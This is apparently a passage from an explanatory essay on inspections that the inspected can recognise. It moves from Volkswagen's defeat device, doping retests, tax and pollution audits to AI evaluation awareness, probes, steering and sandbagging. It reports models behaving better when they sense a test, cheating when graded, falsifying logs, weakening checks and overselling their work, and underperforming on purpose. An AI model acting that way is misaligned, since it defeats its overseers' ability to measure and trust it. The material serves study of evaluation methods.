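But hills raised the third car's emissions too, and the second Volkswagen met the limit at a steady speed on some flat stretches. A badly designed emission system might have behaved the same way. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars, and they could not tell from their measurements why the gap existed.

The California Air Resources Board, working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than a year the company blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs that left the real cause hidden. The regulators then threatened not to approve its 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee ignored his instructions and told California's regulators that some of the cars controlled their emissions differently when tested on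 rollers. Volkswagen admitted using a "defeat device" two weeks later. The road test raised the suspicion, but the regulators needed their control over sales and the employee's disclosure to confirm it.

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars had such software. Those with the smaller engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, and those with the larger engine up to nine times. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims. The West Virginia team had received about $69,000 for the road study, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

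### Why the road test worked, and how to beat the next one

The road test was informative because the engineers drove the cars as owners would, so the software controlled emissions as it did for owners. Volkswagen could have passed such a test only by keeping the emission controls fully on in normal driving, which would have defeated the purpose of cheating. In its larger cars, for example, the software saved the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Using more fluid would have required a bigger tank and left less room in the boot, a sacrifice Volkswagen didn't have to make to pass the laboratory test.

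A manufacturer could learn from Volkswagen's mistake and design software to detect road tests too. Portable instruments add weight and attach to the exhaust, so software might be able to detect them. Europe began requiring road tests in 2017, as the ICCT notes, but the rules specify how long a trip lasts and how it divides between city, country and motorway driving. More detailed rules make the trip easier for software to recognise. Some cheats don't need to recognise a particular test. Contag and colleagues found a Fiat model that relied on a timer, which works because official tests are short.

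Regulators can respond by testing cars outside the official test conditions. The ICCT (2019) describes how to look for defeat devices this way, and reports that two Mercedes models, the C180 and C200, probably contain several. Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its tests. Manufacturers can prepare for extra tests too if they learn what they are, so regulators have good reason to publish the emission limits but not the full list of test conditions.

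### Examining old evidence with new methods

Volkswagen also unintentionally provided evidence through an online portal where garages could download official software for repairs. Contag and colleagues collected files from the portal and from car enthusiasts, and wrote a program to search them for the distance limits that the software used to recognise tests. The program successfully analysed 924 files and found a potential defeat device in 406. In 333 of these, at least one test profile was switched on.

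Analyzing a file took less than two minutes on average, and the results showed how the software had changed over the years. Versions for the Passat from December 2014 included the steering check, so Volkswagen was still distributing a refined defeat device after California had started to investigate. The company could hardly erase these files once other people had copies.

The same search would work less well on future cars. The program finds only software that compares a trip with stored distance limits, and a manufacturer that has read the paper could use something else, such as a timer. A new way of reading evidence works best on evidence the source produced before anyone had thought of the method.

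Sports authorities create such evidence deliberately. The International Olympic Committee has stored athletes' urine and blood samples since the 2004 Athens Games, originally for eight years and now for up to ten, so that laboratories can test them again when methods improve. When it retested samples from the 2008 Beijing Games for CERA, a long-acting drug that boosts red blood cells, it caught five athletes, including the winner of the men's 1,500 metres.

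Retesting stored samples from the 2012 London Games added far more cases than the five added by retesting samples from Athens. Tests at the time of the London Games led to nine violations. Later analysis led to another 73, and 31 medals were withdrawn, according to the International Testing Agency, which completed the programme for the Olympic committee.

Many of the London cases depended on better knowledge of how the body breaks down steroids. Chemists had discovered breakdown products that stay in urine for weeks, while the older tests detected traces that disappear much sooner. An athlete who had stopped taking a drug in time to pass the 2012 test could still have the longer-lasting products in her sample.

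If samples aren't stored, an athlete who cheats needs to know only the current tests. She can even send a sample to a private laboratory beforehand to check that she would pass. Once her real sample is in a freezer, she also has to worry about any test that chemists might invent in the next decade, and she can't check those in advance. Volkswagen's engineers could cheat much more easily because they knew exactly which test their cars would face.

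The London figures show that a clean result in 2012 was much weaker evidence than it looked. They cannot show how many athletes were doping. Officials chose many of the samples because the athlete or the sport seemed risky, and even the new methods would miss some drugs.

Storing samples for later testing is better at revealing cheating than at deterring it. Suppose a medal is worth £100,000 to an athlete in prizes and sponsorship, and exposure eight years later would cost her only £80,000 because she would have retired by then. She would still gain by doping even if she were certain that a later test would catch her. Athletes who are still competing, or who care a lot about their reputation, have more to lose.

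The source must also be unable to reach the samples. Richard McLaren's investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency (2016) found that Russian officials at the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi had secretly opened supposedly tamper-proof bottles and replaced athletes' urine with clean urine collected earlier. Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the Sochi laboratory and later exposed the scheme, had helped discover some of the long-lasting steroid traces, so athletes he helped were much less likely to be surprised by future tests.

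### Income that somebody else reports

A source may destroy the records it holds before anyone can check them with a new method. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents as Volkswagen prepared to confess, though the company later recovered many of them. A reader is safer if somebody with no reason to help the source holds another copy.

Denmark's tax system uses records the taxpayer cannot prepare for most personal income. Employers report wages directly to the tax authority, and banks report interest. The authority enters these figures on the tax return before the taxpayer sees it. It receives figures for other income, such as the profits of a small business, only if the taxpayer declares them.

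In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues compared the two kinds of income in an experiment with the Danish tax authority. They drew a representative sample of taxpayers, which numbered 42,784 according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the American National Bureau of Economic Research. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately left the rest unaudited.

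The auditors found that taxpayers had concealed only about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, but roughly 40% of the income they had to report themselves. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was only around 2%. Someone who saw only that rate might conclude that Danes are exceptionally honest about tax.

Even people with a lot of self-reported income concealed almost none of what third parties had reported. They therefore behaved differently depending on whether the authority had another source for the figure, which counts against the idea that the self-employed are simply less honest than employees. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes pay most of their tax more because they are unable to cheat than because they are unwilling.

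The following year the authority sent letters to randomly chosen employees from both groups. Some letters warned that the authority would certainly audit the recipient's next return, and others gave a 50% chance. The letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where almost nothing was left to correct. Being audited the year before had the same pattern of effects. The 50% letter is an example of a random inspection that worked even though the inspector had announced the odds.

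These rates cover only the evasion that auditors could detect. A builder who takes cash and keeps no record may deceive even a thorough auditor, so the true evasion rate for self-reported income was probably higher.

Third-party reports are also less reliable if the third party shares the source's interest. An employer and a worker can both save tax by agreeing on a low official wage and paying the rest in cash. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016), Kleven, Kreiner and Saez argue that such agreements are hard to keep up in large firms, because too many people know about them. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance each year of revealing the secret, perhaps after a quarrel. The annual chance of exposure is then about 5% for a firm with five employees and 87% for one with 200.

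### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported unfavorable results could expect to lose the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, reports a test of a different arrangement, carried out with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group continued to hire their own auditors. For the 233 plants in the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians returned to a random sample of these 233 plants and repeated the measurements. In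 the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, as they would if auditors had changed failing readings into passing ones.

These figures suggest, roughly, that a favourable report was weak evidence that a plant was clean. Out of 100 plants, 59 were over the limit, and auditors reported only seven as over it. If all seven reports were correct and every clean plant got a favourable report, then 52 of the 59 dirty plants, or 88%, got one too. A clean plant was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely as a dirty one to get a favourable report (a likelihood ratio of about 1.1).

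Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. If the same reduction applied to these particle readings, about 18% of dirty plants would get a favourable report, and the ratio for such a report would rise to 5.7. Some auditors worked under both arrangements during the same period and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from a better choice of auditors.

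At the end of the experiment, independent teams measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants with the new audits polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Before the new audits, a plant could satisfy the regulator by paying for a favorable report. Once it could no longer do that, it had more reason to reduce its pollution.

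The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered most, because the plants got all the parts together. Central payment removes the auditor's reason to please the plant, but it would not by itself stop a lazy auditor from inventing readings instead of visiting the plant. Having technicians repeat some of the measurements addresses both problems, as long as nobody can bribe the technicians.

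### Tip-offs, costs and familiar inspections

An inspector who is honest about his readings can still sell the date of his visit. The effect is the same as when a source recognises an inspection for itself. Let r be the share of inspections that the factory learns about in time to comply. It can then dump on every day except those. It gains 1 when nobody comes and loses 9 when an inspector arrives unexpectedly, so on average it earns:

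(1 − p) − 9p(1 − r)

Setting this to zero gives the chance of inspection that the city needs:

p = 1/(10 − 9r)

| Share of inspections the factory learns about in time | Chance of inspection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Half | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| All | 100% |

A few leaks are tolerable because the city can make up for them with more inspections. But if the factory learns about nearly every inspection in advance, adding more helps little, and the money is better spent on preventing leaks or making inspections harder to recognise. In the laboratory, Volkswagen's software was close to the case in the last row, so testing more cars in the same way would have achieved nothing.

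Raising the probability of inspection, p in the inspection game, can also achieve little when the penalty L is small. In a second experiment in Gujarat, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of inspection for some plants and chose the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more. When the regulator's inspectors chose which plants to visit, they found more of the extreme polluters than the random visits did. Their local knowledge was valuable because the regulator was unlikely to punish minor violations severely, and a visit deters a plant only if it can lead to a penalty.

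If all inspections are targeted, a source that learns what attracts inspectors can avoid drawing their attention. To counter this, a regulator can send most of its inspectors where they expect to find violations and keep some visits random. The random visits also show how often plants outside the usual targets break the rules.

Random inspections also burden honest sources. If the chance of inspection is 10% each day, a factory that never dumps still has to interrupt its work about twice every 20 days. Random testing can be much more intrusive for people. Leading athletes have to tell the authorities where they will be for an hour of every day, so that a tester can arrive without warning.

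A regulator that raises the penalty can make fewer visits, but each mistake becomes more serious. Suppose 2% of visits to an honest factory wrongly report a violation. With a 10% chance of a visit each day and a £9,000 penalty, wrongful penalties cost the factory an average of £18 a day. With a 1% chance and a £99,000 penalty, they cost about £20. But each penalty is now eleven times as large and might bankrupt the factory. A regulator that relies on rare inspections and heavy penalties therefore has more reason to repeat a failed test before acting on it.

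Even good inspections become less effective once sources learn what to expect. If inspectors always arrive on weekdays, plants learn to dump at weekends, and once a few drivers have described a road test, others know what the equipment looks like. Inspectors should vary the hour, place and method, and save some methods for later years. They can also check whether the routine inspection is becoming less effective by giving a random sample of sources an unfamiliar one as well, much as Chicago retested some of its classes.

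## Testing AI systems that can tell they are being tested

Large language models can often recognise a test that nobody has described to them, whereas Volkswagen's software could recognise only the tests that engineers had programmed into it. According to OpenAI's post *How we measure alignment*, more capable models are better at spotting synthetic data, inconsistent replies from the software tools they use, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A newer model may therefore recognise a test setting as artificial even if earlier models did not.

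Developers test a model before release to find out how it will behave when people use it. In one test, the model has to record readings that exceed a permitted limit, and the testers check whether it falsifies the log to avoid a penalty. An honest log is good evidence of how the model would keep real logs only if it would have written the same thing outside a test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition does not imply that the model is conscious. It is stated if it appears in the model's answer or in its chain of thought, the working text that many models write before answering, and unstated if researchers can find it only in the model's internal calculations.

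A model's awareness of a test does no harm to the test if the model behaves as it would have without that awareness. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this property "evaluation invariance". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks for it in its document on how Claude should behave. Claude may say that it suspects a test, but it should act as if the consequences could be real. An evaluator therefore has to find out how often a model recognises tests and whether doing so changes its behaviour.

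### Reasoning about the grader

A tabletop player is "metagaming" when they choose a move using knowledge from outside the game. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI apply the word to AI models that reason about grading or oversight that isn't part of the situation in front of them. In one example, a model given an impossible programming task reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer.

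Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. A model that obeys a user only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it is in ordinary use and doesn't guess whether it is being tested. In some of the reasoning that Schoen and Nitishinskaya read, the model switched between "the evaluation" and "the training environment", so they could not tell which one it thought it was in. A model can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. For example, it might recognize a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that it gets a better grade for following them.

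Their study traced how the habit arose in o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, during a stretch of training that rewarded the model for solving difficult tasks and came before any safety training. The share of safety tests in which the model stated that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were safety tests. In tests of ability, that share stayed at zero, but the broader habit of metagaming became more common in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming rose steadily in the log test while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

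In many of the safety tests, the rate of bad actions rose or stayed about as high as before. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite earlier experiments on the finished o3, which found that statements such as "This looks like a test of alignment" affected how often it misbehaved.

OpenAI then gave the model safety training. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts and bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The researchers say they cannot yet tell whether the model in the log test learned to keep honest logs for the intended reasons or learned to leave its thoughts about the grader out of its reasoning. Reasoning text is weaker evidence if training rewards how it looks.

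### Counting stated awareness

The easiest way to measure awareness is to search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. The review *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks 10 to 15% of the time in Anthropic's behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. More recently, the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report released with a model, as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so.

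The rate of stated awareness depends heavily on the test. On one set of artificial situations that Anthropic used to tempt Sonnet 4.5 to misbehave, the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training. Anthropic described the set as "very similar to ones we used in training", so part of the 80% may reflect familiarity with that kind of exercise rather than a general ability to recognise tests.

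Apollo Research tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 but issued no formal assessment because it saw high rates of evaluation awareness. It did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and named evaluation awareness as its main concern about the alignment evidence. METR answered "Uncertain" when asked whether it agreed that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals.

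Apollo's choice was sensible given the evidence it had. If a model writes that it is in a safety test and then behaves well, it may be safe, or it may behave well only when observed. But Apollo couldn't conclude that Opus 4.6 was unsafe either. A high rate of awareness is a reason to do more experiments, but it does not by itself show whether the model was safe.

Results are harder to interpret when a model rarely mentions being tested, because it might not have noticed the test or might have noticed without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed several models whose internal workings are open to outside researchers and found that most of them almost never mentioned a test in situations designed to tempt them into harmful actions. Researchers have to look inside such a model to tell whether it noticed.

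### How a probe reads a model's activations

A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate something about the model's state, such as whether it is treating a conversation as a test.

A toy example with three numbers shows one way to build a probe. Suppose researchers run a model on many texts from tests and many from ordinary use. In the tests the activations average (2, 1, 0), and in ordinary use they average (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the second list from the first gives (2, 0, −1), which is the direction in which the activations move when the text comes from a test. The probe multiplies each activation by the matching number in this direction and adds up the results:

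score = 2 × first activation + 0 × second activation − 1 × third activation

The average test scores 4 and the average ordinary conversation scores −1, so the researchers might put the dividing line halfway, at 1.5. A new conversation with activations (1.5, 3, 0.5) scores 2.5, which is above the line, so the probe classifies it as one the model is treating as a test. Real probes work with thousands of numbers, and researchers usually let an algorithm find the best direction.

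A high probe score shows only that the activations resemble those from the test examples. If those examples were also tidier or longer than ordinary messages, the probe may be detecting tidiness or length. It will also miss any representation of "this is a test" that doesn't lie along a single direction. Even an accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

Anthropic has also trained language models to describe another model's activations in words. They produced descriptions of Claude Mythos Preview's activations such as "this appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation" when Mythos Preview's reasoning didn't mention a test. The descriptions are easier to understand than a score, but they can include details that aren't in the activations.

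### What the internal measurements count

Published rates of awareness can differ widely because they count different things.

| Model | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | How often the model stated that it was in a test | 10 to 15% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Turns in an audit that showed awareness, mostly unstated | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Whole transcripts that showed awareness in internal measurements | about 29% |
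| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Whole transcripts in which internal awareness seemed to shape a choice | 43% |

A transcript contains several turns, so the rate of test awareness per transcript is normally higher than the rate per turn. For example, if each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 55% of ten-turn transcripts would show it at least once.

The figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from a more demanding procedure. As cheema describes it, an AI investigator with tools for reading activations examines each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The same measure gave 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5, so the change of method doesn't fully explain the increase to 43% for Mythos 5.2.

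cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changed those choices. The model might have become more careful, or more willing to do whatever it thought the test rewarded. The judge is also interpreting a connection between activations and behaviour, and nobody has yet removed the awareness to see whether the choices would change.

A rough calculation shows how much the rate could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 of 1,000 test runs, and recognises the test in a share a of them. The most dangerous possibility is that it always behaves well when it recognises a test. If the runs it recognised were otherwise similar to the rest, then:

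rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise the test = observed rate / (1 − a)

If the model is aware of the test in 43% of runs and never misbehaves in those runs, the observed misbehaviour rate of 0.5% implies a rate of about 0.9% when it is unaware. That rate rises to 5% if the model is aware in 90% of runs, and to 50% if it is aware in 99%. The share of misbehaviour hidden this way equals the share of runs in which the model is aware.

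Measurements of how often models recognise tests are probably too low. According to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The runs a model recognises as tests may also differ from the rest. Extreme situations, for example, could be the easiest to recognise and also give the model the strongest incentive to misbehave. Comparing aware runs with unaware ones would then mix the effect of awareness with the effect of the situation, so evaluators need experiments that change one and keep the other fixed.

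### Suppressing the representation of a test

One such experiment, called steering, changes the model's activations along the direction that a probe finds. In the toy example, researchers could subtract half of (2, 0, −1) from the activations (1.5, 3, 0.5) while the model is running. This leaves (0.5, 3, 1), which scores 0, so the model now processes the conversation more like ordinary use. The text of the test stays the same, so a change in behaviour is due to the change in the activations.

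According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic suppressed one direction in the model that separated testing from conversation. This made the model mention tests less and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. The steered model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

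Any large disturbance might make a model behave oddly, so researchers also pushed the activations in random directions. Those pushes had substantially smaller effects, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. But the other directions that Anthropic had linked to evaluation awareness had much smaller effects too. The result therefore depends on the choice of direction, and the one that worked may also represent something else, such as how formal the conversation is.

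The comparison with older models is also uneven, because steering removed some of the benefit Opus 4.6 got from recognising the tests, while Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 kept whatever benefit they got. A fair ranking would require steering all the models.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced such behaviour. Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, counts this among the reasons to treat evaluation awareness as a serious problem for safety testing. On this evidence, at least some models behave better because they think they are being tested, so their test results make them look safer than they are.

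### Changing the words of the test

Evaluators who cannot access a model's activations can change the prompt instead. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which a probe scored how much each prompt looked like a test. The researchers then rewrote the prompts to look more like messages from ordinary users, with less structure and no labels, but kept the same request. A language model judged the answers to both versions. Across the models tested, deception fell by an average of about 25% and honesty rose by about 13% with the more natural prompts.

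These models therefore looked worse in the test-like version, the opposite of what happened with Opus 4.6. The shorter prompts may have changed the answers for reasons unrelated to awareness, since people answer a casual question differently from a formal one. The method also leaves deeper clues in place, such as an implausible task.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that, in the models it studied, awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task made sense than on how realistic the surroundings were. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking also eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. Evaluators may therefore reduce awareness more by making the task plausible or deleting such instructions than by adding realistic detail, such as convincing emails for a fictional company.

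Telling a model that it is being graded can make its behaviour much worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, named Hacker Opus, on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. Hacker Opus cheated readily on benchmarks, but on safety tests unrelated to grading it behaved no worse than the normal model, and it refused to help a user with a terrorist plot. It stopped refusing such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible in its environment.

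Hacker Opus is an extreme case by design. It shows that a model can learn to behave one way on graded tasks and another way on everything else, and that its behaviour on graded tasks can be more harmful. A safety test that openly announced a grade would have made Hacker Opus look much worse than it was in ordinary conversation.

Two versions of one model can react differently to the same added line. In a tentative test in November 2026, one such line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A single small test can't establish why. The line may change how a model understands its situation, and it may also act as an ordinary instruction that one version follows better than the other. An evaluator who measured the effect on Fable 5.1 and assumed it would be the same for Fable 5.2 would have greatly underestimated it.

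### What the model takes the test to be about

These results are easier to reconcile if awareness isn't a single trait. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divides stated awareness into two kinds, depending on whether a model's reasoning treats a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions or as a test of its limits. The study tested Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, on the FORTRESS prompts. When its reasoning described a test of ability, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often, depending on how the researchers had steered it.

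A count of all the model's remarks about tests would combine those that make it more compliant with those that make it less compliant. If the two kinds were equally common, the average effect could be close to zero even though each remark predicted a large change. The effect of suppressing test awareness in general would also be unpredictable, because it would depend on which kind was more common in that set of prompts.

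### OpenAI compares a test with real use

Evaluators can avoid some of this uncertainty by looking at what a model does when nobody is testing it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in real use. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks by using software tools. In both settings, the agent encountered something like a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond.

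Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a test called "Respect Warnings". To compare the test with real work, the researchers searched anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, for decisions that depended on a similar distinction. They then subtracted one success rate from the other, so a gap of zero would mean that agents respected warnings as often in the test as in real work.

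All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. If models simply behaved better whenever they recognised a test, they should have done better in this one.

| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the model stated that it was in an evaluation, across the six models | 57.0 to 83.7% | 4.6 to 23.5% |

The models were fairly good at telling the test from real use. Statements that "this is an evaluation" were between 2.4 and about 18 times as common in the test. But the models also sometimes mistook real work for a test, at rates far above the roughly 0.01% of internal Codex conversations in which Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming. The two studies covered different models, and Hsu and Arnesen selected moments when an agent met an obstacle, which is when it would have the most reason to suspect a test.

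The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered more. Suppose an agent is tidying a company's files and finds a note saying not to delete a certain folder until the auditors have seen it. A careful employee would leave the folder alone. But attackers plant instructions in files to take control of AI agents, which is called prompt injection. An agent that thinks it is being tested for resistance to prompt injection might ignore the note and delete the folder, because ignoring planted text would be the right answer in that test.

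In the study, 46.1% of all test attempts succeeded. The success rate was 61.3% when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection. If all attempts had succeeded at the 61.3% rate, the overall rate would have been about 15 points higher. That is more than the smallest gap between test and real use but less than half of the largest, so wrong guesses about the test's purpose probably don't fully explain the gaps.

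Those figures show only an association, because a confusing situation could have led to both a wrong guess and a wrong action. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the agents. Telling agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Their success rate rose substantially when they were told the correct purpose of the test and fell substantially when they were told the wrong one.

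Announcing an evaluation had no effect, but this is limited evidence that believing they are being evaluated doesn't influence the models' behaviour. In most attempts they already said they were being evaluated, so the announcement often gave them no new information. Removing the belief could still have changed their behaviour, as it did in Opus 4.6. The evidence that naming the evaluation's purpose has an effect is stronger, because the researchers produced changes in both directions.

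According to Infobae, the researchers acknowledge that the matching of test attempts to real cases is approximate and that six models are a small sample. If the warnings in real work were clearer than in the tests, or ignoring them less tempting, agents would respect them more often even if they were unaware of being tested. All six models also came from one company and faced one kind of test. A model that correctly guessed the purpose of every test could still look better in tests than in real use.

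OpenAI reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The scores could therefore help a developer choose between two models, although they were a poor estimate of how often either model would ignore a warning in real use.

### Making the test out of real use

Developers can also build tests from real conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method called Deployment Simulation. Researchers take an anonymised conversation between a user and an older model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write one in its place. They then count how often various kinds of misbehaviour appear.

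OpenAI tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million conversations. For one of them, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see any data from real use. When the rate of a problem had changed significantly from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. When asked whether it was in a test, a model correctly identified the standard safety tests at least 98.9% of the time, but models could barely distinguish the replayed conversations from real use, as *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports.

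The method works less well for agents, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and a replay has to simulate those results. OpenAI notes that models can spot inconsistencies in the simulated results. Outsiders also have no access to a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether outsiders could use public collections of chats instead.

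Another approach is to search records of real work instead of running a test. Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents (*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, 2026). In one public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its work without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of overselling. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the tests had been converted.

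In sessions from Transluce's own staff, the corresponding rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two groups used different models for different work, so a rate measured on one group of users may not predict the rate for another well. Real sessions also contain few opportunities for the worst behaviour. If a search of 8,600 sessions finds no case of a particular catastrophic action, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,900, at the usual 95% confidence level. Evaluators invent dangerous situations because they can't wait for them to occur.

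A test can mislead even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs a company's security systems in a realistic exercise, believing the work is real. If the developer then gives it a different security job, it may act differently because the exercise was a poor imitation of that job. Removing evaluation awareness would not solve this ordinary testing problem.

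### Whether awareness makes safety tests worthless

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that a model's awareness of being tested compromises evaluators' conclusions unless they take countermeasures. Thezvi goes further and expects future Astra models to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. The case for concern rests partly on Opus 4.6 and Hobbhahn's experiments, where behaviour got worse without awareness. Evaluators will also have fewer unaware runs to learn from if each generation continues to recognise more tests.

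However, models often behave badly even when they are aware of being tested. During o3's training, stated awareness rose tenfold without making the model behave better. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied said in most attempts that they were being tested, yet they ignored warnings more often than they did at work. A model that understood the test and was trying to pass would have done better.

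This evidence refutes the claim that a model that can tell it is being tested always looks safer than it is, but it offers much less reassurance about future models. Hsu and Arnesen's agents failed partly because they misread the purpose of the test, and a more capable model should misread it less often. The score could then rise from 46% towards 61% with no change in how the model treats real warnings. A developer who saw only the scores would conclude that the new model was safer.

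Both sets of experiments found that a model's interpretation of its situation can change its behaviour substantially, but the direction of the change has varied with the model and the test. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction for a model's awareness of being tested, and have to measure its effect on the particular model and behaviour.

### What a passed test supports

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 runs of a safety test without misbehaving. If knowing it was being tested had no effect on the model, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. If the model recognises the test in 43% of runs and always behaves well in those, only the other 570 runs are informative, and the limit rises to about 0.5%. If it recognises the test in 99% of runs, only ten are informative, and the limit is 26%. Another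 1,000 runs of the same test would add only about ten more informative ones.

An evaluator who suppresses a model's representation of being tested and still finds no misbehaviour can give the pass much more weight. The evaluator should first check that the suppression works, for example by confirming that the model mentions tests less often. If misbehaviour increases, as it did with Opus 4.6, the pass without suppression mainly shows that the model behaves well when it believes it is being tested. The evaluator should then base the decision on the higher rate, and treat even that as a possible underestimate because some awareness may remain.

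If a model does worse in the test than in matched real cases, a pass is more reassuring and a fail less alarming, because the test was apparently harder than real work. This applies only to the behaviour the researchers compared. Agents that respect more warnings in real work than in a test may still be less honest in real work about what they have finished. Researchers also have to repeat the comparison for each new model, because the gap could disappear or reverse once a model correctly guesses the purpose of the test.

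The published audit figures for Mythos 5.2 show that the model was often aware of being tested, but not how that awareness affected its behavior. The 43% can't simply replace m in the staging formula, because m is the share of unsafe models that would pass by behaving differently in a test, and the 43% is a share of one model's transcripts. A reader of the system card can reasonably conclude that the model usually behaves well in situations like those in the audit. To conclude that it would behave equally well in real use, the reader would need to know how it behaved in the same situations after Anthropic suppressed the awareness, or how it handled comparable cases in real use.

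## Testing AI systems that may hide what they can do

Developers test what a model can do as well as how it tends to behave. For example, they might check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and add safeguards if it scores too high. A model that recognises such a test could avoid the safeguards by giving wrong answers. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

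A correct solution to a hard problem is strong evidence of ability, because a model without the ability can't produce one unless the answer leaked or the model cheated on the scoring. A failure is weaker evidence, since it shows inability only if the model was trying.

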